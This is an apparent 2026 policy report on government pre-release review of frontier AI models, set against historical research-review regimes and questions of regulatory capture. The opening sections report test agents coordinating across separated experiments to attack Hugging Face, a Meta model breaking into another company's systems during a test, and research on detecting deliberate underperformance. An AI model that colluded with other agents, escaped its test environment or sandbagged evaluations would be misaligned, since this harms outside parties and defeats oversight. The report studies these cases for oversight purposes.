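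The attack on Hugging Face, also in July, did not depend on a release. OpenAI was running cyber tests on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages from the evening of 8 July, and about 700 took part in the attack, which started on 11 July and wound down the next day. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched on 9 July, and an internal model that the public could not use. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to early May.

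A review that starts up to 30 days before a model goes to partners is badly timed for this sort of danger, because the internal model had no such date. Testing one copy at a time might not have revealed the problem either, because the agents could only have done this together. An inspector would have had to look at how OpenAI was running its experiments, which the order doesn't cover. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are building their systems.

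More testing also creates more chances for accidents. In August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, after the testing firm Irregular set up the environment wrongly. A good capability test uses an unfiltered model under realistic conditions, so an agent can do damage if the tester makes a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. That makes the tests safer, but testers may miss skills that a model could use only with a real connection.

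### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed. If the safeguards fail at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, that chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, so the testers can rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. They can't rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in 10 million similar attempts.

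| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 2.8 million |
| 300 | 1% | About 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble what users will try, that testers notice every failure, and that the released model is the one they tested and behaves the same way. Attackers break the second assumption because they choose their requests deliberately, not at random. Once one of them finds a method that works, thousands of others can copy it.

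AISI's July exercise shows how little a small number of runs can establish. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models never misbehaved, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each on average. Nine runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of 28 per cent, which is higher than Mythos 5's. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

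A single failure, by contrast, can be very informative. AISI changed how it tests after only ten bad runs. Pre-release testing is therefore better at finding problems for the developer to fix than at certifying that a model has none, and the agencies should describe their results that way.

### Counting what testers miss

To show how well the reviews work, the agencies could publish a short record for each model some months after its release. It would give the dates of access, the version tested, the number of trials with and without safeguards, how many serious weaknesses the testers reported, how many the developer fixed before launch, and how many other people found later. If testers had reported 30 of the 40 serious weaknesses eventually found in a year's releases (invented figures), they would have caught at most three quarters of all those present. The agencies could publish these counts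 without revealing any test questions.

Two teams working separately could estimate how many weaknesses neither has found. Suppose CAISI finds 20 in a model, AISI finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. AISI has then found half of CAISI's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all the model's weaknesses. If its 15 are about half, the total is about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses. The method also requires AISI to have enough time with the model before launch.

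To check whether they can detect deliberate underperformance, testers need cases where somebody already knows the answer. AISI ran such an exercise in 2025, an "auditing game" that tried ten methods of detecting models that hide their abilities. Developers could test the government's reviewers in the same way by occasionally submitting a model with a concealed weakness that the developer knows about. After an accident, investigators need much more than test scores. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved. CAISI could start with the smallest item, the date it first tested Fable's safeguards.

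## How much does review deter research?

Scientists who decide against a project rarely announce it, and the project produces no paper or rejection letter, so nobody can count it. Counting the research that did go ahead isn't enough, because output also rises and falls with funding, fashion and war. To measure deterrence, a study needs to compare the research a rule covered with similar research it did not cover, which shows roughly what would have happened without the rule.

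Review is meant to deter some research. If a virologist drops an experiment that a competent panel would have stopped, review has served its purpose with little effort. But review does harm when researchers also abandon harmless or valuable work, and a simple count of abandoned projects does not separate that work from the experiments a panel would have stopped.

The best evidence comes from two studies with comparison groups, one on secret patents and one on dangerous microbes. Both measure the effects of rules far stricter than journal review or voluntary 30-day government access to an AI model. Counts of halted projects and refused contracts are weaker evidence because they record real events but don't show what would have happened without the rules. Forecasts by people who oppose a rule are weaker still, though they are sometimes right.

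### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm national defence. An inventor under such an order got no patent and could not disclose the invention without permission. From 1941, unauthorised disclosure carried up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed during the war. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

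Because secrecy ended suddenly in 1945, an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to compare long secrecy with short. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead measured how the gap between the two groups, within the same field and filing year, changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

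Among patent holders with no war research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer. The difference came from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without suppressing the ideas permanently.

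Companies with a high share of secret patent applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. Some may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but Gross thinks many cut back on research, because large companies would have reacted more strongly if companies had only changed how they protected their inventions. Secrecy also kept products off the market. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about a tenth of the new terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy.

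Officials also considered thousands of applications for secrecy and let them go. Gross found no loss of citations among the 13,131 of these that became patents, so the damage came from secrecy rather than from review. But the office wrote to applicants only when it issued an order, so many of those it cleared may never have known about the review, in which case it couldn't have changed their plans.

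A 30-day hold on an AI model is much closer in length to a secrecy order issued in the last months of the war than to one issued in 1940. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study can't show that brief secrecy is harmless, because it compares inventions kept secret for longer with those kept secret only briefly. The policy also achieved its aim, since new technical words from secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the orders ended.

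### The price of a paper on anthrax

After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on select agents. Laboratories had to register the microbes they held, the government checked the background of everyone with access, and unregistered possession became a crime. Dias, Casman and colleagues (2010) looked for an effect on American research by counting anthrax and Ebola papers per million dollars of funding, before and after 2002. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. The first three columns below come from Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, and the last is calculated by division.

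| Microbe | Under the rules | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The study's headline claim, a two- to fivefold rise in cost per paper, is based on the figures for anthrax and Ebola. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, for reasons unrelated to the rules. Dividing out that general rise leaves an additional increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

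Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect. Morse notes that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing, or the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which enforces the rules, and co-chaired the committee that planned their first version in the 1990s, but the objection is sound. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research also grew quickly after the attacks, and a new laboratory spends money for years before it publishes much. The comparison with *Klebsiella* does not account well for this delay unless funding for *Klebsiella* research grew just as fast.

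Researchers published more papers a year on both anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and new scientists joined the field, although many soon left. American work with foreign laboratories declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The rules made each paper more expensive, but the government provided enough funding for output to grow anyway. A privately funded field might not have had enough money to cover the higher cost.

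Researchers told Casman that they had spent research funds on guards, cameras and walls, and some said their projects took twice as long. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, the Army virologist Lisa Hensley recalls getting clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months before they could start training in a laboratory one level below. Hensley's team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. Part of this burden came from the Army's own rules, which go further than the law.

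Scientists who complained about the rules generally did not want to abolish them. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 per cent of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, but also a later survey in which 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

### The pathogen research pauses

In January 2012, while the two H5N1 papers were awaiting publication, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day halt to experiments on how the virus spreads between mammals. The halt lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

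The government itself imposed the next pause in October 2014, when it halted funding for riskier experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), work already under way on government contracts stopped, while scientists with grants were asked to pause voluntarily.

That November, officials told the government's biosecurity board that they expected the pause to affect about 18 projects (NSABB's *Meeting Minutes*, 2014), but the final number was 21. *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* reports that NIH later exempted ten, and Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* describes these as work on flu or MERS. The other 11 had no exception when the pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months. If all 11 would otherwise have run for the whole pause, they lost about 35 years of project time in total.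 That is an upper limit, since most grants would have ended sooner, and it is tiny compared with the tens of thousands of grants that NIH funds.

Even if review stops little research overall, it can seriously set back a few researchers. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told the board that the pause had a significant impact on the laboratories it reached. It reached some of them by mistake, and NIH had to write again to the researchers it had first contacted to clarify that it had not meant to stop surveillance or the routine study of viruses found in nature. This is a clear example of a chilling effect, because the pause might have halted work that officials agreed was harmless.

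The count of 21 leaves out proposals that nobody wrote. Kawaoka, one of the scientists behind the H5N1 papers, gave an example when the pause ended. His Wisconsin team had been studying mutations that help bird flu adapt to mammals in a system without live virus, and would now propose testing them on real viruses (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The team had kept working but chose a safer experiment that answered a narrower question. Whether that was a loss depends on how much the live-virus work would have added.

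Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that continued pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs, but nobody has shown that they did. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who wanted stricter review, argued that some questions only dangerous experiments can answer are not very useful, because every natural strain is different. Paul Duprex, then a virologist at Boston University, was among the scientists who wondered whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field. Comparing vaccine progress for viruses with and without paused research might help, but with so few projects it would be hard to separate the effect of the pause from luck.

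In later suspensions, researchers had to judge their own work quickly. According to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2025), NIH's plan of 18 June 2025 gave grant holders until 30 June to review their portfolios for projects covered by the president's May order. With 12 days to decide and their funding at stake, some may well have reported harmless projects to be safe.

### Contracts that universities turned down

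Universities sometimes refuse research money because the contract limits what they can publish or whom they can employ. In 2003, two associations of research universities asked 20 institutions to record every such clause over about six months. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* lists 138 clauses, of which 105 restricted publication. The most common, with 47 cases, was a Defense Department clause that barred the university from releasing any unclassified information about the project without an official's approval. The university had to request approval at least 45 days before the planned release.

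Most of these disputes ended in agreement. Universities negotiated new wording in 19 of the 47 cases, accepted the clause in 18 and refused the award in three. Talks were continuing in the other seven. Sixteen of the 18 acceptances came from two universities, so willingness to accept review varied greatly between institutions.

The associations repeated the survey with the same 20 universities in the second half of 2007. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) counted 180 clauses, but universities refused only 16 awards over them, compared with 15 in the first survey. Nearly all the increase in clauses came from new kinds, including 26 clauses that mentioned export controls. According to the report, universities had also become better at spotting and recording such clauses.

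Refusals did less harm than delays and restrictions. In the first survey, three quarters of the negotiations that the associations timed took more than a month, and three negotiations took more than six months. A doctoral student waiting for a project to start can lose most of a year to such a delay. In several cases in 2007, the university accepted the money but graduate students could not take part. One university had already worked on a defence project for a year when the company in charge told it that all publications must carry a warning about export-controlled information, a condition that was not in its contract.

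These surveys have no comparison group and no total number of awards, so they can't show what share of research ran into trouble. They also can't show whether the problem was new. Brickley's *Contract conflicts* reports that Duke University used to see about one contract a year that required officials to review manuscripts before publication, but the task force had no systematic figures from before 2003. The universities were also campaigning against the clauses. Still, a refused award is a definite, dated event, which makes this better evidence than a general complaint.

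Surveys of scientists of Chinese descent, sometimes cited as evidence about export rules, measure how the wider security climate affects people who have done nothing wrong. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 such scientists at American universities. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. They answered soon after the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme, had prosecuted several academics, and at a time of widespread hostility towards Asian Americans. The results don't show how much of the fear came from the deemed-export rule, which most of these scientists may never have dealt with.

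### A rule that changed before anyone could measure it

In December 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control systems that create or operate "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run commands. They wanted to stop companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version, which would also have required licences for technology used to develop such software.

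Security researchers objected that they use the same techniques to fix software. An engineer in Texas who finds a flaw in a German company's software, for example, may need to write a program that exploits the flaw to prove it is real, and then explain the program to the company. Under the proposed rule, that explanation might have needed an export licence, and so might the same conversation with an Indian colleague at the next desk. Google warned that it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. If a licence took weeks, attackers might find the flaw before the company could fix it.

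BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and did not put the rule into effect. American negotiators renegotiated with the other members, and in December 2017 the group exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. BIS adopted its own version, with those exemptions, in 2021.

Because the 2015 proposal never took effect, nobody could test its critics' prediction in the United States, though one event supported it. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from running a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers show flaws to manufacturers for prizes, because licences were hard to get in countries that had adopted the controls. The European Union had adopted them at the end of 2014, so European researchers could be compared with American ones for the next few years. If Europeans had begun to report fewer flaws to foreign companies while Americans carried on as before, the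 critics' case would have been much stronger than comments alone could make it.

### Fields that grew anyway

Cryptography is the best evidence against the view that review greatly deters research. Academic work on it grew rapidly from the late 1970s, when strong ciphers were still classed as munitions, and its main annual conference began in 1981. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order of the kind Gross studied on George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it within months. By the time officials relaxed the export rules in 2000, university researchers had published most of the methods that protect internet traffic.

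That history shows that a field can flourish under export controls, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them, so the controls may still have deterred some research. They restricted products much more than papers, so they mainly harmed commercial software.

The evidence from biology is similar. Journals have refused very few papers on security grounds, so refusals cannot have suppressed much research directly. Authors might still avoid a topic because they expect trouble, but most editors had no written policy that could deter them. The large measured effects come from rules that impose years of secrecy or require guards and background checks, which burden researchers far more than a request to cut a paragraph.

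### What 2026 has shown about AI

The scheme for AI models is only a few months old, and most claims about its effect on research are forecasts. The table separates the forecasts from what people could observe by early December.

| Group | Observed in 2026 | Predicted but not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | About two weeks of limited release for GPT-5.6; nearly three weeks without Fable 5 | Abandoned projects, or models held back for fear of refusal |
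| Foreign staff | Two weeks without Mythos 5 at Anthropic, and longer without Fable 5 | Resignations and fewer foreign applicants |
| Outside researchers | No Mythos 5.1 for Britain's AISI; fewer public results from CAISI | Less independent research on the strongest models |
| Open-weight developers | Uncertainty about whether they may take part | Lost customers, or an advantage over reviewed rivals |

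The delays are real, but they are weak evidence of how much review deters research, because they delayed a product and the longest came from the export order, not the voluntary scheme. Stratfor's *U.S.: Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) announced a chill only three days after the order, before anyone could have measured one. Users who were running experiments on Fable certainly lost time, but it is unknown how many there were or whether they just switched to another model.

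The lockout's effect on foreign staff may outlast the lockout. An engineer who lost access to the company's best model overnight because of nationality has reason to consider a job in London or Toronto. But the lockout was short, and good pay and interesting work are strong reasons to stay. Without figures on departures, either outcome is plausible.

If Nolan is right that developers' own employees lose access during a review, the scheme could also slow research inside the companies. A developer that submitted four models a year for the full 30 days each could lose the use of its newest model for 120 days. Its engineers would still have the previous model, so the slowdown would depend on how much better each new model is. It would be greatest for a company whose models do much of its research.

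Gross's results suggest that follow-on work by researchers outside the companies is worth watching. A university team that isn't a trusted partner cannot study a covered model until its general release. A month's delay would hardly matter to most academic projects, which take much longer. If a developer limited a model to partners for a year, outsiders would be writing about the safety of systems the industry had already replaced.

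Some open-weight developers fear losing customers to government-approved models, but Nolan also reports a forecast that facing fewer obstacles could help them catch up with the leaders. Sales and release dates over the next year or two should show which effect is larger.

### Data that would settle the question

Models just below the NSA's threshold are an unusually good comparison group for those just above it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency covers any model scoring 70 or more on its benchmark. A model that scores 71 is hardly more capable than one that scores 69, but only the first is covered. Officials could compare how long developers take to release models in the two groups. If the averages were 60 days above the threshold and 35 below, the scheme would be adding about 25 days. The agency could publish that difference without revealing any scores. There may be only a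 handful of models near the threshold each year, so an early estimate would be rough.

The scores could also provide evidence of deterrence that leaves no other trace. If many more models scored just below the threshold than just above it, developers would probably be holding back cyber abilities to avoid the scheme. Officials might welcome that if the missing abilities were mainly useful for attacks, but regret it if defenders had wanted them. Because the threshold is secret, it is harder for developers to stay just below it, but the assessments they get from officials would give them some idea of where it is.

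To measure the effect on foreign staff, Anthropic could publish its resignation and offer-acceptance rates from before and after June, separately for Americans and foreigners. Other developers' figures for the same months would show how much of any change happened across the industry. To measure the effect on outside research, librarians could count the papers that test each major model in the year after its launch, and compare models released first to partners with those released directly to the public.

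Biologists have a similar chance to measure deterrence with the research policy of July 2026. NIH could count proposals on the affected microbes and on similar ones outside the policy, beginning with those submitted several years before it took effect. It should count proposals as well as papers because scientists who give up an idea usually do so before applying for funding. Casman's team had to work backwards from published papers years after the rules had changed, but NIH already has the earlier proposals on file and can start now.

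## Who gains influence over the reviewer?

A reviewer who can delay a product, or decide who gets it first, is worth influencing. Critics of the review systems compared here have accused companies, spies, politicians and scientists of influencing reviewers. Most of these accusations are based on who benefited, which is weak evidence.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what somebody who alleges capture should have to show:

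- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards a special interest
- deliberate action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A motive is not enough to prove capture, because almost any rule helps somebody. The two Harvard scholars give the example of a son who quarrels bitterly with his father days before the father is murdered. Detectives should investigate the son, but the quarrel alone would not justify convicting him. The scholars also warn against relying on a memorable quotation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, since the commission would come to share the railways' views. His letter is only one interested lawyer's prediction,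 though scholars have cited it ever since as proof of capture.

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or completely replaced. They use "corrosive capture" for cases where special interests loosen rules instead of tightening them against competitors. They wrote their definition of capture with regulated industries in mind but accept that other interests can also capture regulation, so the definition can be applied to a security agency or a group of politicians.

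They admit that such a demanding test will miss some real cases, and accept this because they think false accusations are more common. That trade-off is harder to accept when the review is secret, because evidence of deliberate action usually comes from memos, drafts and meeting notes that outsiders can't read. A failure to prove capture is therefore only weak evidence that a secret review is sound.

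### The NSA and the civilian standards agency

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading part in securing government computers, including many that held nothing classified. Members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency setting rules for civilian departments. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress assigned standards for unclassified federal systems to the agency that soon became NIST and left the NSA to offer technical advice. The public interest is unusually easy to identify in this case because Congress had written it into law.

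In March 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum that set up a joint working group, with three members from each agency, to review technical matters before NIST made them public. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technology, concluded in 1994 that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA much more authority than the Act had. The NSA had negotiated a shift, at least on paper, away from the stated public interest. But NIST had far fewer cryptographers and a legal duty to draw on the NSA's advice, so its managers had ordinary reasons to sign.

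The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, was meant to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police with legal authority listen. The NSA designed its secret cipher, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. NIST adopted the design as a federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all the public comments it received were hostile. The NSA was undoubtedly involved, but the White House had openly chosen to preserve wiretapping, so the critics' real objection was to that policy. The same is true of the NSA's role in export controls, where protecting signals intelligence was an official aim.

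The random number standard Dual_EC comes much closer to meeting the test. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make keys. Dual_EC generates them from two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which the NSA supplied. At each step, the generator uses a secret number *s* to compute the point *R* = *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of *R*'s first coordinate. It then computes *sP* to get its next secret number.

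If whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*, they can reconstruct *R* from the output and compute *eR* = *esQ* = *sP*, which gives the generator's next secret and so every number that follows. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Anyone who doesn't know *e* has no practical way to work it out from *P* and *Q*.

NIST published the standard in 2006. In 2007 the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the possible trapdoor at a conference. Many cryptographers avoided the generator, but the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its toolkits. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a back door. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC that autumn, according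 to a timeline by one of its cryptographers, Kelsey (2015). NIST withdrew its support for the algorithm in April 2014. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) notes that the affair had by then cast doubt on NIST's reputation as an independent scientific agency.

NIST asked its standing advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong with Dual_EC, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the committee's report, presents the experts' findings, which identified several procedural weaknesses that let Dual_EC into the standard. NIST acknowledged that the algorithm was included despite known concerns about its security. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto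 standard, NIST advisers find* attributes the failure to NIST's lack of expertise in some areas of cryptography and its excessive trust in the NSA.

The experts had about two months, and the NSA's own procedures were outside their brief. Their review is therefore good evidence of how NIST failed but not of what the NSA intended. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the public interest was a generator that nobody could secretly predict, the standard departed from that interest, and the NSA supplied the suspect part. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency kept *e*, though the leaked documents make it likely. This is the strongest case of capture in the regimes compared here. It was probably weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because people kept relying, with good reason, on NIST's other cryptographic standards.

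Shumow and Ferguson could discover the trapdoor only because NIST had published the algorithm.

### Exporters who advise and scientists who review scientists

BIS runs technical advisory committees made up of government officials and people from the industries it regulates. They advise on matters such as which technical limits make sense and whether foreign companies sell equivalent goods. BIS needs this advice because a chip maker knows better than a licensing officer what its rivals can produce. But the chip maker also profits if officials set a limit just above its best-selling product. Because the committees give companies a channel for influence, there is reason to check the decisions that follow their advice, though this isn't evidence that any particular limit was wrong.

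In December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review that criticised BIS for approving too many exports of sensitive technology to China and called for a stricter approach. The review clearly defines the public interest, putting national security well ahead of sales. But Congress had also told BIS to consider the effect of controls on the American economy, so an official who approves a sale may be following the law. High approval rates don't show that exporters have captured the bureau either, because exporters seldom apply when they expect a refusal. To show capture, the committee would need cases in which officials had good evidence of danger, heard from the exporter and then approved the sale without a sound reason.

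Health agencies have a different conflict of interest, because they oversee research that they also pay for. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Department of Health and Human Services' reviews of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens fell short of effective oversight. The department's policy covered projects that officials "reasonably anticipated" would create such a pathogen, but gave them no standard for judging this. NIH, which wanted the research done, could therefore decide which of its projects to refer to the department's reviewers.

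That may be one reason so few projects reached them. The auditors found that NIH could have influenced the process in its own favour, but did not show that it had. Under the July 2026 policy, an independent panel makes the determination, though only after somebody has identified a project that might qualify.

The bird flu reversal of 2012 comes closer to capture by the reviewed profession. After the government's biosecurity board, the NSABB, changed its advice and supported publication, one of its members, Michael Osterholm, wrote to NIH accusing it of arranging the agenda and speakers to favour that result. NIH ran the board and had an interest in the outcome, having funded both research teams. But the researchers had also revised their papers, and the board had heard new arguments about the benefits, so members could have changed their minds without being steered. A record of who chose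 the speakers, and whom they turned down, would help to show whether they were.

### Suspicions about the AI scheme

Critics of the 2026 scheme most often point out that officials showed the rules mainly to large companies. These critics include the more than two dozen organisations whose letter Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The large companies that sell closed models could gain from the reported exemption for open ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that the exempt models cost less, so government testing could help the closed ones compete.

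The innocent explanation is that officials had 60 days and talked to the companies most likely to have a covered model. The invited companies also didn't all have the same interests. Nolan lists Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models, among those at the August meeting. It isn't obvious that the exemption helps the large closed developers, since it also spares their competitors a review. A group might benefit from the exemption, but so far there is no sign that it asked for one.

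The change in the time limit is better documented. It fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the signed order, after the president's former adviser David Sacks reportedly raised concerns. If companies were behind those concerns, this could be corrosive capture, but proving it would also require evidence that 30 days is too short to protect the public. SecureBio did useful work on GPT-6.2 Astra in three weeks, which suggests that 30 days may be enough for some tests.

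Another suspicion concerns the NSA, whose director both sets the threshold for a covered model and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would change this arrangement. The NSA has an interest in a low threshold, because models that find software flaws are useful for breaking into foreign networks and a low threshold would give it early access to more of them. But few other agencies know enough about advanced attacks to set the threshold, and splitting the job would take too long for a 30-day scheme. The order also requires the director to consult civilian officials.

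Nothing suggests that the NSA has misused the threshold, but outsiders couldn't detect misuse because they can't examine the benchmark the way Shumow and Ferguson examined Dual_EC.

Officials also help choose who gets the models first. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a July CNBC report that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen for themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. A government with that power could reward friendly companies with early access or delay access for a hospital run by a critic.

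Officials might also choose better than a developer would, because they know which utilities matter most in an emergency and may know which companies foreign spies have penetrated. A developer is tempted to favour its biggest customers. In August senators argued in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that proper evaluation of frontier models requires a law, and asked the administration to explain its current policy in an unclassified reply within 30 days. Without known criteria, outsiders cannot compare the organisations that officials accepted with those they refused.

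The most serious accusation is that the Commerce Department's June order punished Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports that this led some people to suspect the government was targeting it. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The order followed a warning from Amazon. Commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for that warning because Amazon, though it develops its own AI models, is also a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the company suffered.

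Officials can answer that they acted against Fable because they had received a warning about that model. Stratfor reports that two weeks later they also pressed OpenAI, which was not in the same dispute, to limit GPT-5.6. That counts against the idea that they cared only about Anthropic. They still treated the two companies unequally, since OpenAI faced pressure before a launch while Anthropic had to withdraw a product under threat of penalties. Weaker models could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and Commerce is not known to have restricted any of them.

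There is therefore a plausible motive for retaliation and some evidence of unequal treatment, but no public evidence connects the two. Just Security suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by disclosing what the threat was, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness.

### Research on capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of how the AI industry influences American policy. None of the interviewees then worked for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in ten.

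Most interviewees did not think AI policy was already captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. They feared rules that were too weak more than rules that shut out competitors. They also named 14 different goals for regulation. This shows how hard it is to meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether a policy has departed from it.

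Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and contentious readings of existing law. The study is a useful catalogue of what companies do, but a self-serving argument amounts to capture only if officials change a policy because of it, and news articles seldom show that.

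*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower claim, that companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical information. The study examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies can capture policy through public comments alone.

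Tran and colleagues left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put much of its technical material, and they counted citations rather than measuring effects on the final rules. We also can't infer much about the August framework from their result, because officials consulted companies in private and left no public comments to study.

All three studies are about companies. Nobody appears to have studied systematically whether a security agency or a group of politicians has captured AI policy, although three of the four main suspicions about the 2026 scheme concern such agencies or politicians.

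### Remedies with a track record

Publishing the rules is the easiest remedy, and the State Department did it for 40-bit encryption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of the AI framework. The group's separate statement, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, compares AI review to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Officials could still apply published criteria unfairly, but people could check their decisions against the criteria.

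In 1987, Congress tried to separate the standard-setter from the security agency by giving NIST the legal authority, but NIST still relied on the NSA for much of the expertise. The 2014 review therefore recommended that NIST hire more specialists and be able to evaluate and reject the NSA's advice. If Congress gave CAISI, NIST's small AI testing unit, the final say on covered models without many more staff, CAISI might approve whatever the NSA recommended.

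Open competition has worked better. In the late 1990s NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit replacements for the DES cipher and to attack one another's entries. The winning cipher, designed by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard and is still used around the world. In 2014 the committee recommended more such contests. An AI benchmark has to stay partly secret, but several teams with security clearances could write competing tests, and officials could check whether the tests identify the same models as dangerous.

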